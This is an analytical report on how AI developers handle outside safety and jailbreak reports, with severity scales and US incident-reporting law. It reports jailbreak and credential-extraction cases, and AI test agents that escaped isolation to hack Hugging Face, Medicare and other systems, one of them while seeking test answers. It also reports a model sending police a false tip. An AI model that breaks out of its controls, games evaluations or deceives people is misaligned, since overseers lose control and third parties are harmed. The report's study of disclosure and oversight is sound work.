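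The record doesn't show that the other six ignored CERT/CC, because an entry without a vendor statement is only weak evidence that the vendor didn't respond. In CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), the entry for each of the six reads "We have not received a statement from the vendor", but the summary says that "various affected vendors" provided statements and changed their services. The Time Bandit note has the same inconsistency, with OpenAI's entry left blank even though CERT/CC quotes the company's spokesperson a few paragraphs above.

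More evidence of harm can also change a developer's mind. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google encrypt their models' step-by-step reasoning before returning it to customers, to keep competitors from copying it. In May 2026, a researcher named Green told the companies that people could reuse these encrypted blocks outside the conversation they came from. Green says the companies did not acknowledge any security implications.

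Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, then showed what an attacker could do with this. They took 315,320 encrypted blocks from conversation logs that users had posted online, got weaker models from the same companies to decode them, and recovered 182 passwords, keys and other credentials. They reported the attack before publishing it in August, and all the model developers acknowledged receipt. Afterwards, the researchers could no longer carry out the same attacks.

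Green had reported the underlying weakness, so the companies could have started on a fix months earlier. In their defense, triage teams see many harmless curiosities, and a weakness with no demonstrated use is hard to tell apart from them. But requiring reporters to prove harm had a drawback here, because proving it meant decoding strangers' secrets. Panfilov and colleagues worked in an isolated environment and deleted what they found, but other people with the same idea might not have taken those precautions.

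### Fixes, claimed and checked

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues describe a way to extract part of a language model that customers were already using. They write that they worked with all the affected companies to make sure mitigations were in place before publication. They also sent advance copies to companies that might be vulnerable but whose systems they couldn't test precisely. Another team had independently discovered the same weakness, so a slow response would have been risky.

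The fastest documented repair concerned ordinary account security. Three researchers at the security firm Hacktron used Claude Opus 5 to link two flaws and take over several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Opus 5 Helped Researchers Take Over OpenAI Staff Accounts* (2026), OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after their report, by Hacktron's count, and paid $6,500 on September 1, 2026. The case shows that OpenAI can act within a day when outsiders get into its own systems, though a login flaw is far easier to repair than a jailbreak.

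Developers may fix a flaw promptly without telling users about it. Security researcher Aonan Guan tricked AI agents from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft's GitHub into revealing secret access keys. He reported the problem to Anthropic in October 2025. Anthropic paid him $100, GitHub $500 and Google an undisclosed amount. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties*, none of them published an advisory or a CVE entry, so customers running older versions had no way of knowing they were at risk.

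When a flaw is on a developer's own servers, customers have nothing to update, and the developer often has a policy of not publishing an entry for it. OpenAI generally assigns CVE numbers to flaws in software it distributes but not to flaws on its servers. Outsiders who search the CVE catalog for fixed ChatGPT flaws will therefore miss most of them, even when OpenAI handled the report well.

xAI announced a fix publicly in January 2026, and outsiders could check it. People had been using its image tool to make sexualized pictures of real people, and on January 15 the company announced restrictions. Reporters soon found that the separate Grok app would still produce such images. A check limited to the product that xAI had restricted would have passed. The restrictions followed a public outcry, so this case is evidence about the company's repairs and not about how it treats private reports.

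### The cases by stage reached

The table shows the furthest stage that each report is known to have reached.

| Furthest known stage | Report | Channel | Reply | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No human reply | Barton-Cooper to xAI, October 2025 | Safety email | Automated | Unknown |
| No human reply | Mindgard to Anthropic, April 2026 | User-safety email | Automated, about an account ban | Unknown |
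| No human reply | Rivasseau to Google, May 2026 | Button in Gemini | None | Less detailed harmful answers by June |
| Contact made | Tenable to OpenAI, December 10, 2024 | Email | Same day | No fix by the time of the advisory |
| Contact made | Tenable to OpenAI, December 23, 2024 | Email | Automated, then a question after a week | No fix by the time of the advisory |
| Passed to another team | Rivasseau to OpenAI, May 2026 | Content form | Within days | Unknown |
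| Passed to another team | Rivasseau to Anthropic, from April 2026 | Email, then one employee | From the employee only | Later model blocks the method |
| Closed without a fix | Mindgard to Snap, April 2026 | Safety reporting channel | Within a day | Closed as informative |
| Bounty paid | Guan to Anthropic, Google and GitHub, from October 2025 | Bug bounties | Payment | No public advisory |
| Fix claimed | Carlini and colleagues to several companies, by 2024 | Direct contact | Worked together | Mitigated before publication |
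| Fix claimed | Kuszmar to OpenAI, December 2024 | CERT/CC | Statement within 45 days | Mitigated |
| Fix claimed | Two jailbreaks to seven developers, March–April 2025 | CERT/CC | One statement on file | Some changed their services |
| Fix claimed | Anonymous researcher to OpenAI, May 2025 | Email | After 48 days and a public post | Bug fixed; no leak |
| Fix claimed | Uzonyi to OpenAI, by July 2026 | Bugcrowd | Rejected, then reopened | Fixed; $2,000 |
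| Fix claimed | Hacktron to OpenAI, by September 2026 | Direct report | Within 14 hours | Fixed; $6,500 |
| Fix passed an outside check | Panfilov and colleagues to three developers, by August 2026 | Direct report | Receipt acknowledged | Same attacks stopped working |
| Fix failed an outside check | Complaints about xAI's image tool, January 2026 | Public pressure | Public announcement | Separate app still made the images |

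### Why the cases don't add up to a response rate

Seven of the 17 rows end in a fix that nobody has shown to be incomplete. The rows cover only reports that somebody had a reason to publish, so the share among all reports may be different.

People whom a company ignored are more likely to write about the experience, because they have a grievance and often no other way to get the company's attention. Suppose a developer receives 1,000 reports and answers 800 of them. If 10% of the people it ignored publish an account, and 1% of those it answered do, the public will see 20 accounts of silence and eight of a reply. About 71% of the published accounts would describe silence, even though the developer ignored only 20% of the reports. Nobody knows how much more likely ignored people are to publish, so readers can't work out the true rate from published accounts. None of these developers has published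 the total number of safety reports it receives, including those that arrive by email or through a button.

Confidentiality terms also skew which accounts become public. If the same developer required everyone it answered to stay silent, the eight favorable accounts would go unpublished, leaving only the 20 complaints. The terms can also hide bad experiences, including long waits in the jailbreak bounties.

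Security firms have an incentive to publish their findings, because doing so advertises their work. Tenable, Mindgard and Hacktron all gain from describing a serious flaw in a famous product, whether or not its developer responded well. They are therefore probably less likely than individuals to stay silent, but more likely to focus on dramatic flaws. Reports of duller problems, such as a chatbot giving poor advice on storing medicine, almost never appear in the record.

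A single account can still establish that a particular channel failed on a particular date. Barton-Cooper's email shows that xAI's safety address does not reliably get a human reply, even for a report about chemical weapons, but not how often xAI ignores such reports. The more an account rests on dated messages or a third party's records, the more weight it deserves. By that standard, the CERT/CC notes and the Bugcrowd status of Uzonyi's report are stronger evidence than Gleave's general impression, although his impression covers far more reports.

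Most of the accounts lack the developer's side, which can completely change how a case looks. Until OpenAI explained the audio bug, the anonymous researcher's post appeared to describe a serious data breach that the company had ignored for seven weeks.

Official good news can also mislead. While OpenAI was still analyzing the flaw that Uzonyi had reported, it allowed him to say only that he had "successfully submitted a bug bounty report and received an award". That was true, but a reader who saw only that statement would have counted the case as a simple success, without knowing that a reviewer had first closed the report as not reproducible.

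## Why do some reports go unanswered or unfixed?

Developers publish reasons for refusing categories of reports, but they seldom say why they left a particular report unanswered. Most explanations therefore come from outsiders, who have to guess a company's motives from its policies and behavior. Even a good reason for not fixing a problem may not justify failing to reply to the person who reported it.

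### Flaws without a patch

Google gives two reasons for excluding jailbreaks from its bounty. It says that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", as quoted by AI Frontiers, and that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. Bounties normally pay for defects that an engineer can repair and that endanger someone other than the finder, and in Google's view jailbreaks meet neither condition.

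The technical half of this argument is well supported. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, explains that a model learns from examples where to draw the line between requests to answer and requests to refuse. More examples make the line more accurate but never perfect, so an attacker who fails in one place can look for a gap elsewhere. In February 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute developed a method that makes such gaps easier to find, even without access to a model's internal workings. In April, the institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours. Anthropic, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, likewise suspects that perfect resistance "is not currently possible for any model provider".

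Repairs can also make the product worse. Anthropic screens requests to Claude Fable 5 with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous questions and answers. The company deliberately set them to block many requests that were probably harmless. When it trained a new classifier to stop the technique Amazon's researchers found, the model began refusing more ordinary coding and debugging requests. Conventional software patches don't usually have this effect.

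But a developer that can't prevent every jailbreak may still be able to stop one that has been reported. Anthropic announced its new classifier, which blocks nearly all uses of the reported technique, 18 days after the government's order. In the same AI Frontiers article, Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute Google's claim, saying that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. If they are right, one well-documented report could be enough to start a useful repair. They give no figures for how many kinds of jailbreak these methods stop, so Google may still be right about the hardest ones.

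*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from Gleave's organization FAR.AI, tests how much it would cost an attacker to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held up, while xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300. All four models have the basic weakness that CNAS describes, so that weakness can't explain the difference. FAR.AI also proposed a minimum standard made up entirely of defenses that some developers already use.

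Gleave runs FAR.AI, so this isn't independent support for his argument. Researchers have also found a universal jailbreak that got one of the two stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol, to help with cyberattacks. Still, Google could apparently make its models much harder to break with existing methods.

The argument that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session may justify excluding jailbreaks from a security bounty, but it doesn't justify giving them a worse reporting channel. Barton-Cooper and Gleave could flag individual answers in Gemini's reporting tools but found no way to describe the method behind a jailbreak. A separate form for legal complaints includes a warning that submitting it "does not guarantee that any action will be taken".

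Neither of Google's arguments explains why some reports go unanswered. Snap took less than a day to tell Mindgard that it would not treat its chatbot's behavior as a security vulnerability. A developer that considers a jailbreak unfixable could reply just as quickly.

### Too many reports

Reports now arrive faster than many teams can read them. The best-known case is curl, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* describes how the project stopped paying bounties and left HackerOne in early 2026, after receiving many poor reports generated with AI. The project tried taking reports through GitHub and email, found that these worked less well, and returned to HackerOne a month later without the bounties.

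In April, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that junk reports were "not a problem anymore". The project was receiving more and better reports, and the rate of confirmed vulnerabilities had passed its 2024 level. Ending the payments probably helped, but AI tools were also getting better at finding real flaws, so curl's experience doesn't show how much of the improvement came from ending them.

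The better reports created more work for maintainers, who can dismiss a bad report but have to fix a real flaw. Stenberg expects the increase in reports to make overload worse. Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel, called the kernel's security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because so many people were finding the same bugs with the same tools. GitHub now requires a working demonstration with each report.

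Larger organizations are struggling too. More than 700 people registered for a July forum on AI-assisted discovery, where participants said their workloads had risen sharply and automation had brought limited relief (CVE Program, 2026). Deana O'Meara of the chipmaker NVIDIA said that at high volumes it can be hard even to identify which engineering team should handle a finding.

A severe report could get lost among this many others. Triage staff could once take a long, well-organized and technically fluent report as a sign of a serious reporter, but a chatbot can now produce one in seconds. Shubham Shah, a respected security researcher, says that organizations are taking far longer to review legitimate reports and that some programs can't distinguish him from "a researcher that doesn't have any credibility".

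Whether this could excuse months of silence depends on how much a developer would have to read. Suppose a developer receives 1,000 safety reports a month, ten of them genuine and severe. Staff first spend two minutes on each report, which takes 33 hours. They pick out nine of the ten severe reports and, by mistake, 5% of the other 990. That leaves about 59 reports to read properly, which takes 29 hours at half an hour each. If AI-written reports are so convincing that staff pick out half of the 990 instead, they have 504 reports to read properly, which takes 252 hours.

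| Invented example | 5% of other reports get through | 50% get through |
|---|---|---|
| Reports to read properly | 59 | 504 |
| Total hours a month, including the first look | 62 | 285 |
| Full-time staff needed, at 160 hours a month | 0.4 | 1.8 |

Many volunteer projects could not hire two extra full-time staff, but a company whose models have hundreds of millions of users could. A thumbs-down button may collect far more than 1,000 complaints a month, and no company could answer each one personally, which is a good reason to give severe reports their own channel.

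The volume of reports also explains the known cases poorly. Three reporters had trouble getting an answer from the safety addresses at xAI and Anthropic. Reports sent to those addresses earn no payment, so senders lack the incentive that Stenberg blamed for the junk reports sent to curl. Mindgard received an automatic reply from Anthropic about an account ban, which suggests that the company had mistaken Mindgard's report for a customer's appeal. Better sorting would fix that without anyone having to read more reports.

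These complaints also began before the flood of reports. Piao and colleagues cite earlier research in which bug hunters described delayed replies, disputes over severity and limited feedback. Boucher and colleagues told companies about flaws in the companies' language systems, and most did not fix them at the time.

The number of reports is a better explanation for slow repairs. By November 2026, outside software maintainers had fixed only a small share of the flaws that Anthropic reported directly to them. AI may both cause and ease this problem. At the CVE Program's forum, Chris Nims of the bank Capital One discussed AI-generated fixes. People still reviewed these fixes, but about 80% needed no human changes. Such fixes help with faulty code, but someone who repairs a jailbreak also has to check that the model still answers legitimate questions.

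### Who decides how serious a report is

A developer may read a report, understand it and still do nothing because it considers the problem minor. There are good reasons to let developers make this judgment. They can see how people use a model, know which other safeguards an attacker would have to pass, and receive enough reports to compare them. Reporters see only their own finding and may overestimate how serious it is.

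Developers also have a reason to underrate the reports they receive. They like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing, so admitting that someone found a universal jailbreak damages their reputation, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue. Developers often grade reports by unpublished rules, and a finding that one company rates as most severe may barely interest another.

In early July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) to try to solve the second problem. Anthropic developed it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, which gives selected organizations access to the more powerful Claude Mythos 5 for defensive work. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes CJS as modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual severity scale for software flaws.

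Anthropic intends each of the scale's five levels to be several times more serious than the one below it. Assessors may rate a jailbreak above its calculated score, for instance if the developer can't stop it quickly or an attacker could combine it with other unfixed problems. This partly answers Google's argument about long-term work, because a problem that is hard to fix can rank as more urgent on this scale.

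CNAS had proposed its own four measures a few days earlier. The two schemes overlap, but each covers something that the other lacks.

| What assessors judge | Anthropic's draft | CNAS's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Danger of what the jailbreak unlocks | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| Range of requests it works on | Breadth, for cyberattacks only | Universality, within or across subjects |
| Whether it works in long conversations and tasks | No separate measure | Depth |
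| Effort needed to turn it into an attack | Ease of weaponization | No separate measure |
| How easily others could get it | Discoverability | Diffusion |

CJS covers only cyber jailbreaks, so it leaves out most of what people report about AI. It also lets the developer do the grading and gives the reporter no way to appeal.

Amazon's finding shows why it matters who grades a report. Weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Fable 5 had written code to exploit a vulnerability in only one case, and Anthropic found that every other model it tested could do the same. The jailbreak would therefore probably score zero for capability gain and count as informational, but the US government considered the finding serious enough to restrict the model.

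Anthropic designed a draft scale on which its own disputed case scores zero, so it should expect some suspicion. But measuring a jailbreak against what attackers can already do is reasonable, and CNAS suggested something similar before Anthropic published the draft. Even if the two sides had agreed on the scale, they could still have disagreed about the score, because it depends on tests of other models, which Anthropic had run itself.

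CNAS wants two US government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the National Security Agency, to reproduce reported jailbreaks, try them on other companies' models and assess the danger. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose letting an independent expert hear appeals. If a company overrode the expert, its leadership would have to approve the decision and include it in published statistics.

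The industry is moving toward a common scale. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed a CVSS-style system in November that grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. This proposal may have a better chance of wide use than CJS because the group's members include OpenAI, which Anthropic did not name among its CJS partners.

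### A record that plaintiffs could use

Fear of lawsuits could discourage a company from looking closely at a report. To win a negligence case, an injured person generally has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the injury. Proof that the company knew about the danger helps a great deal. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that a developer has a perverse incentive to leave a jailbreak report unacknowledged. They quote legal scholars who warned in 2024 that documenting a model's risks "might later help plaintiffs establish negligence".

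The argument is most convincing for internal records. Suppose an engineer reproduces the nurse's dosing error, records that it could kill a child, and closes the report as an accepted risk. If a child is later harmed, the parents' lawyer will want that record, which would not exist if nobody had opened the nurse's email.

But the nurse would still have a dated copy of the email, and an automatic acknowledgement would show that it arrived. The lawyer could argue that the company ignored a clear warning, which may well look worse to a jury than a careful decision that turned out to be wrong.

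A formula that the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947 makes the problem clearer. Under it, a defendant is negligent if:

B < P × L

B is the burden of taking a precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. The nurse's report gives the company reason to think P is higher than it had assumed. The report may also reduce B, because engineers no longer have to search for the flaw. Both changes make doing nothing harder to defend, whether or not the company replies.

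US evidence law also gives some protection to companies that make repairs. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a plaintiff generally can't use a safety measure taken after an injury to prove negligence. The rule doesn't cover earlier repairs or the warning, so companies still have an incentive to avoid keeping records. But a company that ignores safety reports for legal reasons also takes a considerable legal risk.

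There is little evidence that any developer leaves reports unanswered or unfixed to limit its liability. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that in April 2026 OpenAI testified in support of SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm traceable to the most advanced AI. Anthropic lobbied against the bill, and OpenAI retreated from its support after a public backlash. This shows that OpenAI cared about liability, but it is not evidence of how the company handled reports.

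Legal caution may explain vague replies better than missing ones. Snap's reply to Mindgard and OpenAI's acknowledgement to Uzonyi both conceded very little. xAI's automatic response to Barton-Cooper makes less sense as a legal strategy, because it helps prove that xAI received the report without showing that anyone considered it.

### Outside pressure and the Fable 5 suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. Within days, US officials heard that Amazon researchers had found a way around its safeguards. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report for the researchers' role. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in calls with senior officials that the bypass was narrow, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*.

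He didn't persuade them, and at 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received an order barring all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. CNAS writes that this was the first time the US government had used export controls to restrict an AI model.

Accounts differ on how much chance Anthropic had to act before the order. CNAS writes that the order came when the company "did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access". A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the company had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had not heard earlier of a national security threat. Both could be true if Anthropic knew about the jailbreak but not about the government's alarm. Neither account gives the date Anthropic first learned of the jailbreak,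 so the case can't be used to measure its normal response time.

Anthropic spent the next two weeks working with the government. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the aim was to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. The government lifted the controls on June 30, the same day Anthropic announced the new classifier, its work on a severity scale and the HackerOne program for cyber jailbreaks.

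Barton-Cooper and Gleave contrast the open cyber program with Anthropic's bounty for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological and similar weapons, which binds participants to secrecy. They write that the difference "appears" to come from the strength of outside pressure rather than the severity of the risk.

Anthropic confirms the connection for some of the changes. It trained the classifier specifically to block the behavior in Amazon's report, and it writes that "these events have made clear" the need for a consistent way to assess jailbreaks. Anthropic introduces the reporting program in the same announcement but doesn't say that the suspension prompted it, so that link is an inference from timing.

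Anthropic might have opened the program anyway. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*, an external bug bounty tested the model's safeguards before the release. There is also a reasonable argument for treating cyber jailbreaks more openly than biological ones. Defenders need to find software vulnerabilities to fix them, and Anthropic argues that they gain more from responsible disclosure than attackers do. That could explain why the cyber program is more open, but not why Anthropic announced it on the day the controls ended. Pressure probably at least made Anthropic open the program sooner.

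Companies responded after public pressure in other cases too. The anonymous researcher went weeks without a real answer from OpenAI, then heard from its security team the morning after posting a public warning. xAI restricted its image tool after an outcry. Each company may already have been working on the problem, but the repeated timing makes coincidence less likely.

If developers do respond mainly to pressure, they won't necessarily fix the most dangerous flaws fastest. Anthropic maintains that the technique Amazon found allowed only routine defensive work, yet it trained a classifier to block the technique and accepted more false alarms for programmers. Amazon's finding had the White House's attention, while a nurse who reports a dosing error would have no comparable way to make a developer hurry.

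## What do laws require when a safety problem is reported?

Laws on reporting AI safety problems mainly govern what a developer must tell a government. California began requiring AI developers to report certain safety incidents in 2026, similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the beginning of 2027, and the EU has its own reporting requirement. These laws do very little for someone outside the company who reports a flaw, especially if the flaw hasn't hurt anyone yet.

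### What counts as an incident in California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known as SB 53, applies to companies that develop the most advanced AI models. When one of them discovers a *critical safety incident* involving such a model, it has 15 days to tell the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency. Some of the law's other duties apply only to large companies, but this one covers smaller frontier developers too. There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

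- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), changes them or copies them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. Tests designed to provoke this behavior don't count.

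The threshold for a catastrophe is high. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Orders California Agencies to Develop New AI Safety Plans* (2026) summarizes it as at least 50 deaths, theft or damage exceeding $1 billion, or anything involving chemical or biological weapons. The definition also excludes harm from information that people could have found in much the same form without an AI model.

The law therefore doesn't cover most of the harm that AI products do to individuals. Suppose a parent follows the pharmacy chatbot's advice and gives a double dose, and the child is hospitalized. The OECD would call this an incident. Under SB 53 it probably isn't a critical safety incident, because nobody accessed or changed the model's weights without authorization, harm to one child is far below the threshold for a catastrophe, and a model that gives a wrong answer has neither escaped its developer's control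 nor deceived it. The developer therefore probably wouldn't have to report the case to the state, even if it knew about it.

Legislators described a wider purpose in the bill's findings. They called timely reporting essential for telling authorities about "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety" (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Yet only the fourth category, a model deceiving its developer, can apply before anyone is harmed, and outsiders are badly placed to notice such deception.

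The law has a shorter deadline for emergencies. When a developer discovers that a critical safety incident could kill or seriously injure someone at any moment, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. This deadline applies only if a critical safety incident has already happened, so a newly discovered danger that might cause its first injury tomorrow doesn't usually qualify. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes the rule more broadly than the law does, as covering any accident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

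### What happens to reports from the public

SB 53 gives outsiders a way to report critical safety incidents to the state. The Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) invites both developers and members of the public to report them confidentially, according to the information page for its reporting portal, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

Under the law, a report should include four things: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies as a critical safety incident, a short description, and whether the incident was associated with internal use of the model. A nurse could easily supply the date and the description, but she would need to know the legal definition to explain why the incident qualifies. Only the developer is likely to know whether it was associated with internal use.

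The office must review reports from developers, but it can choose whether to review reports from the public. The reporting provisions set no deadline for a review and don't require the office to reply to the sender. They let the state pass reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, after considering risks such as the exposure of trade secrets. They don't mention passing reports to the developer, whereas CERT/CC exists partly to get reports to the companies that can fix the problem. A report to California's portal might never leave government, so someone who wants a flaw fixed still has to write to the developer.

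According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the law protects employees of frontier developers who report certain risks or violations. Outside researchers who report the same risks don't get this protection and have only a web form for submitting their reports.

SB 53 exempts incident reports from the California Public Records Act, so journalists can't get them through a records request. From January 1, 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce an anonymized, aggregated summary each year of the incidents it has reviewed, leaving out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The summary may show how often developers report serious incidents, but readers won't be able to compare companies or calculate how quickly any of them acted.

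They also may not learn whether anyone had warned the developer. If a company ignored a researcher's email for three months and an attacker then used the flaw she described to cause a catastrophe, the company could give the state all four required pieces of information, on time and truthfully, without mentioning the email.

The public portal's usefulness will depend partly on how California runs it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, includes the triage of incident information among the early choices that will shape the state's management of AI risk for years. The office could become a useful coordinator without any change in the law if it reviewed every public report and sent the credible ones to developers, but the reporting provisions don't require this.

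### Why the Hugging Face attack didn't qualify

During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, experimental OpenAI models bypassed the controls meant to isolate them from the internet, then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), California says that about 700 AI agents took part in the intrusion, which lasted roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face's investigation indicated that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. They accessed five customer datasets.

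California said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). Many people would expect a law on frontier AI safety incidents to cover something like this attack.

The definition explains why. OpenAI had lost control of its models, but there was no report of death or bodily injury, and access to five datasets falls far short of a catastrophe. The category for deceptive models seems a better fit because it doesn't require an injury, but bypassing a technical barrier is not obviously the same as deceiving the people who put it there. Fischer and Presta write that none of the known cases in which AI agents broke out has clearly met the definition. If that remains true, California's first yearly summary could contain almost nothing, even if it is accurate.

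Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, argues that Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed his earlier, stricter bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill would have required outside safety audits, a way to shut models down and clearer legal liability for harm, according to Lost Coast Outpost. It is hard to say whether it would have prevented the attack, but outside auditors could have asked how OpenAI was isolating its models.

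News of other incidents was also slow to reach the people affected. Fischer and Presta describe how Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside lab's test. Google told the public almost two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. After one of OpenAI's agents breached the statistics portal of Australia's Medicare system, OpenAI waited a month and then emailed a general public inbox. Outsiders who report safety problems often have to use the same kind of address because a company offers nothing better. OpenAI later apologized for how it handled the breach.

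California has since sued under broader laws. On November 16, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law and asking the court to end a public nuisance. Bonta alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 occasions when agents escaped its control during testing, but had made only 27 of them public.

The state is seeking $2,500 from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, for each proven violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both defendants, the penalty would be $400,000, a negligible amount for OpenAI. The court might count violations differently, and the state is also seeking restitution, the surrender of profits and binding orders to change OpenAI's practices. Even so, a lawsuit is a slower and less certain way to learn about these incidents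 than a wider reporting rule, which would have revealed them within days.

### When the deadline starts

In July 2026, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police during testing. Anthropic detected this in late September, and the department learned of it in early October, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). Police complained of a delay of roughly two months.

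SB 53's 15-day deadline runs from the discovery of a critical safety incident. The State Assembly's analysis incorrectly describes it as running from the incident itself, which would be much stricter. The false tip injured nobody and would not have been a critical safety incident, but it shows how much the starting point matters. The company might have met a 15-day deadline counted from discovery, but would have missed one counted from the event by more than a month.

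Counting the 15 days from discovery is reasonable, since developers can't report an incident they don't know about, but it also favors developers that don't look for incidents. A company that doesn't read the emails in its safety mailbox could argue that it hasn't discovered the incidents they describe, so the 15 days haven't begun.

New York's RAISE Act, in the text published by the New York State Senate, gives a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to a state office. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns enough facts "to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.

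An email from an outsider could supply those facts. For example, a hospital might send a developer records showing that a model's loss of control injured a patient. The 72 hours could begin when an employee reads the email, even if the company wants another month to investigate. OpenAI has admitted that in Australia it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its internal investigation.

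The RAISE Act is less clear about whether a company has "learned" facts from an email that nobody opened. A court may have little sympathy for a developer that advertises a safety address and then ignores it. The Act therefore gives developers a reason to read outside reports of serious harm promptly. The clause would then require the developer to tell New York, but it doesn't require any answer to the hospital.

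Illinois' SB 315 also has a 72-hour reporting deadline. Fischer and Presta write that both states use essentially the same definition of a critical safety incident as California. Officials will learn about incidents sooner under these two laws, but the Hugging Face attack would probably have fallen outside all three states' laws.

### The changes California is considering

On September 18, Governor Newsom responded to the hacking incidents with *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which gave the Government Operations Agency until November 16 to recommend changes to California's AI safety laws. One of those changes was to widen the definition of critical safety incidents to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents", covering those that large developers had recently reported.

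The recommendations came out on November 18. According to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), they would expand incident reporting and cut the 15-day limit to 48 hours. They would also extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, and let the state order an emergency shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system.

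OpenAI had asked for a stronger law in August, although it had lobbied against SB 53 the year before. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that the company wanted the law to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation for incidents such as breaking into computer systems. One expert told the reporter that the change might also protect OpenAI's lead, because smaller competitors would struggle to pay for the safeguards. The proposal could still be a good one, because the Hugging Face attack happened during an evaluation and monitoring that started only when a product went on sale would have missed it.

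The recommended changes to California law are not yet in force. Four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations (Wolffe, 2026, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules*), and a new Legislature convenes on December 7. On December 1, Governor Newsom said he planned another executive order the following week so that agencies could start preparing before any bills passed. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised "full incident reporting" but hasn't spelled out what that would include.

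If the wider definition passed, an attack like the one on Hugging Face would almost certainly be reportable. An outsider who reports a jailbreak or a dosing error would gain less, because neither is the kind of loss of control that prompted the reform, in which a model does something nobody told it to do. The 48-hour limit would apply to notifying the state, so a developer could meet it without answering the outsider's email. Extending whistleblower protection to contractors wouldn't help the nurse, but it could help a hired tester whose findings the company ignored.

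*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the think tank GovAI, recommends additional requirements. Developers would report near misses and incidents during training, and independent investigators would examine the serious ones. Developers would also make plans to fix the failures, and someone would check that they did. Under SB 53's reporting provisions, a developer that has filed its report doesn't have to update the state on the repair. With GovAI's proposed follow-up, the law could require something close to verified closure.

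More detailed reports would also give plaintiffs more evidence, as Hoefer points out. California's exemption from records requests keeps reports away from journalists, but it doesn't guarantee that plaintiffs can't get them. GovAI suggests testing "safe harbor" arrangements to encourage early and honest reporting. It would be hard to protect companies that report their mistakes without also protecting those that ignored a warning for months.

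### Europe's broader duty

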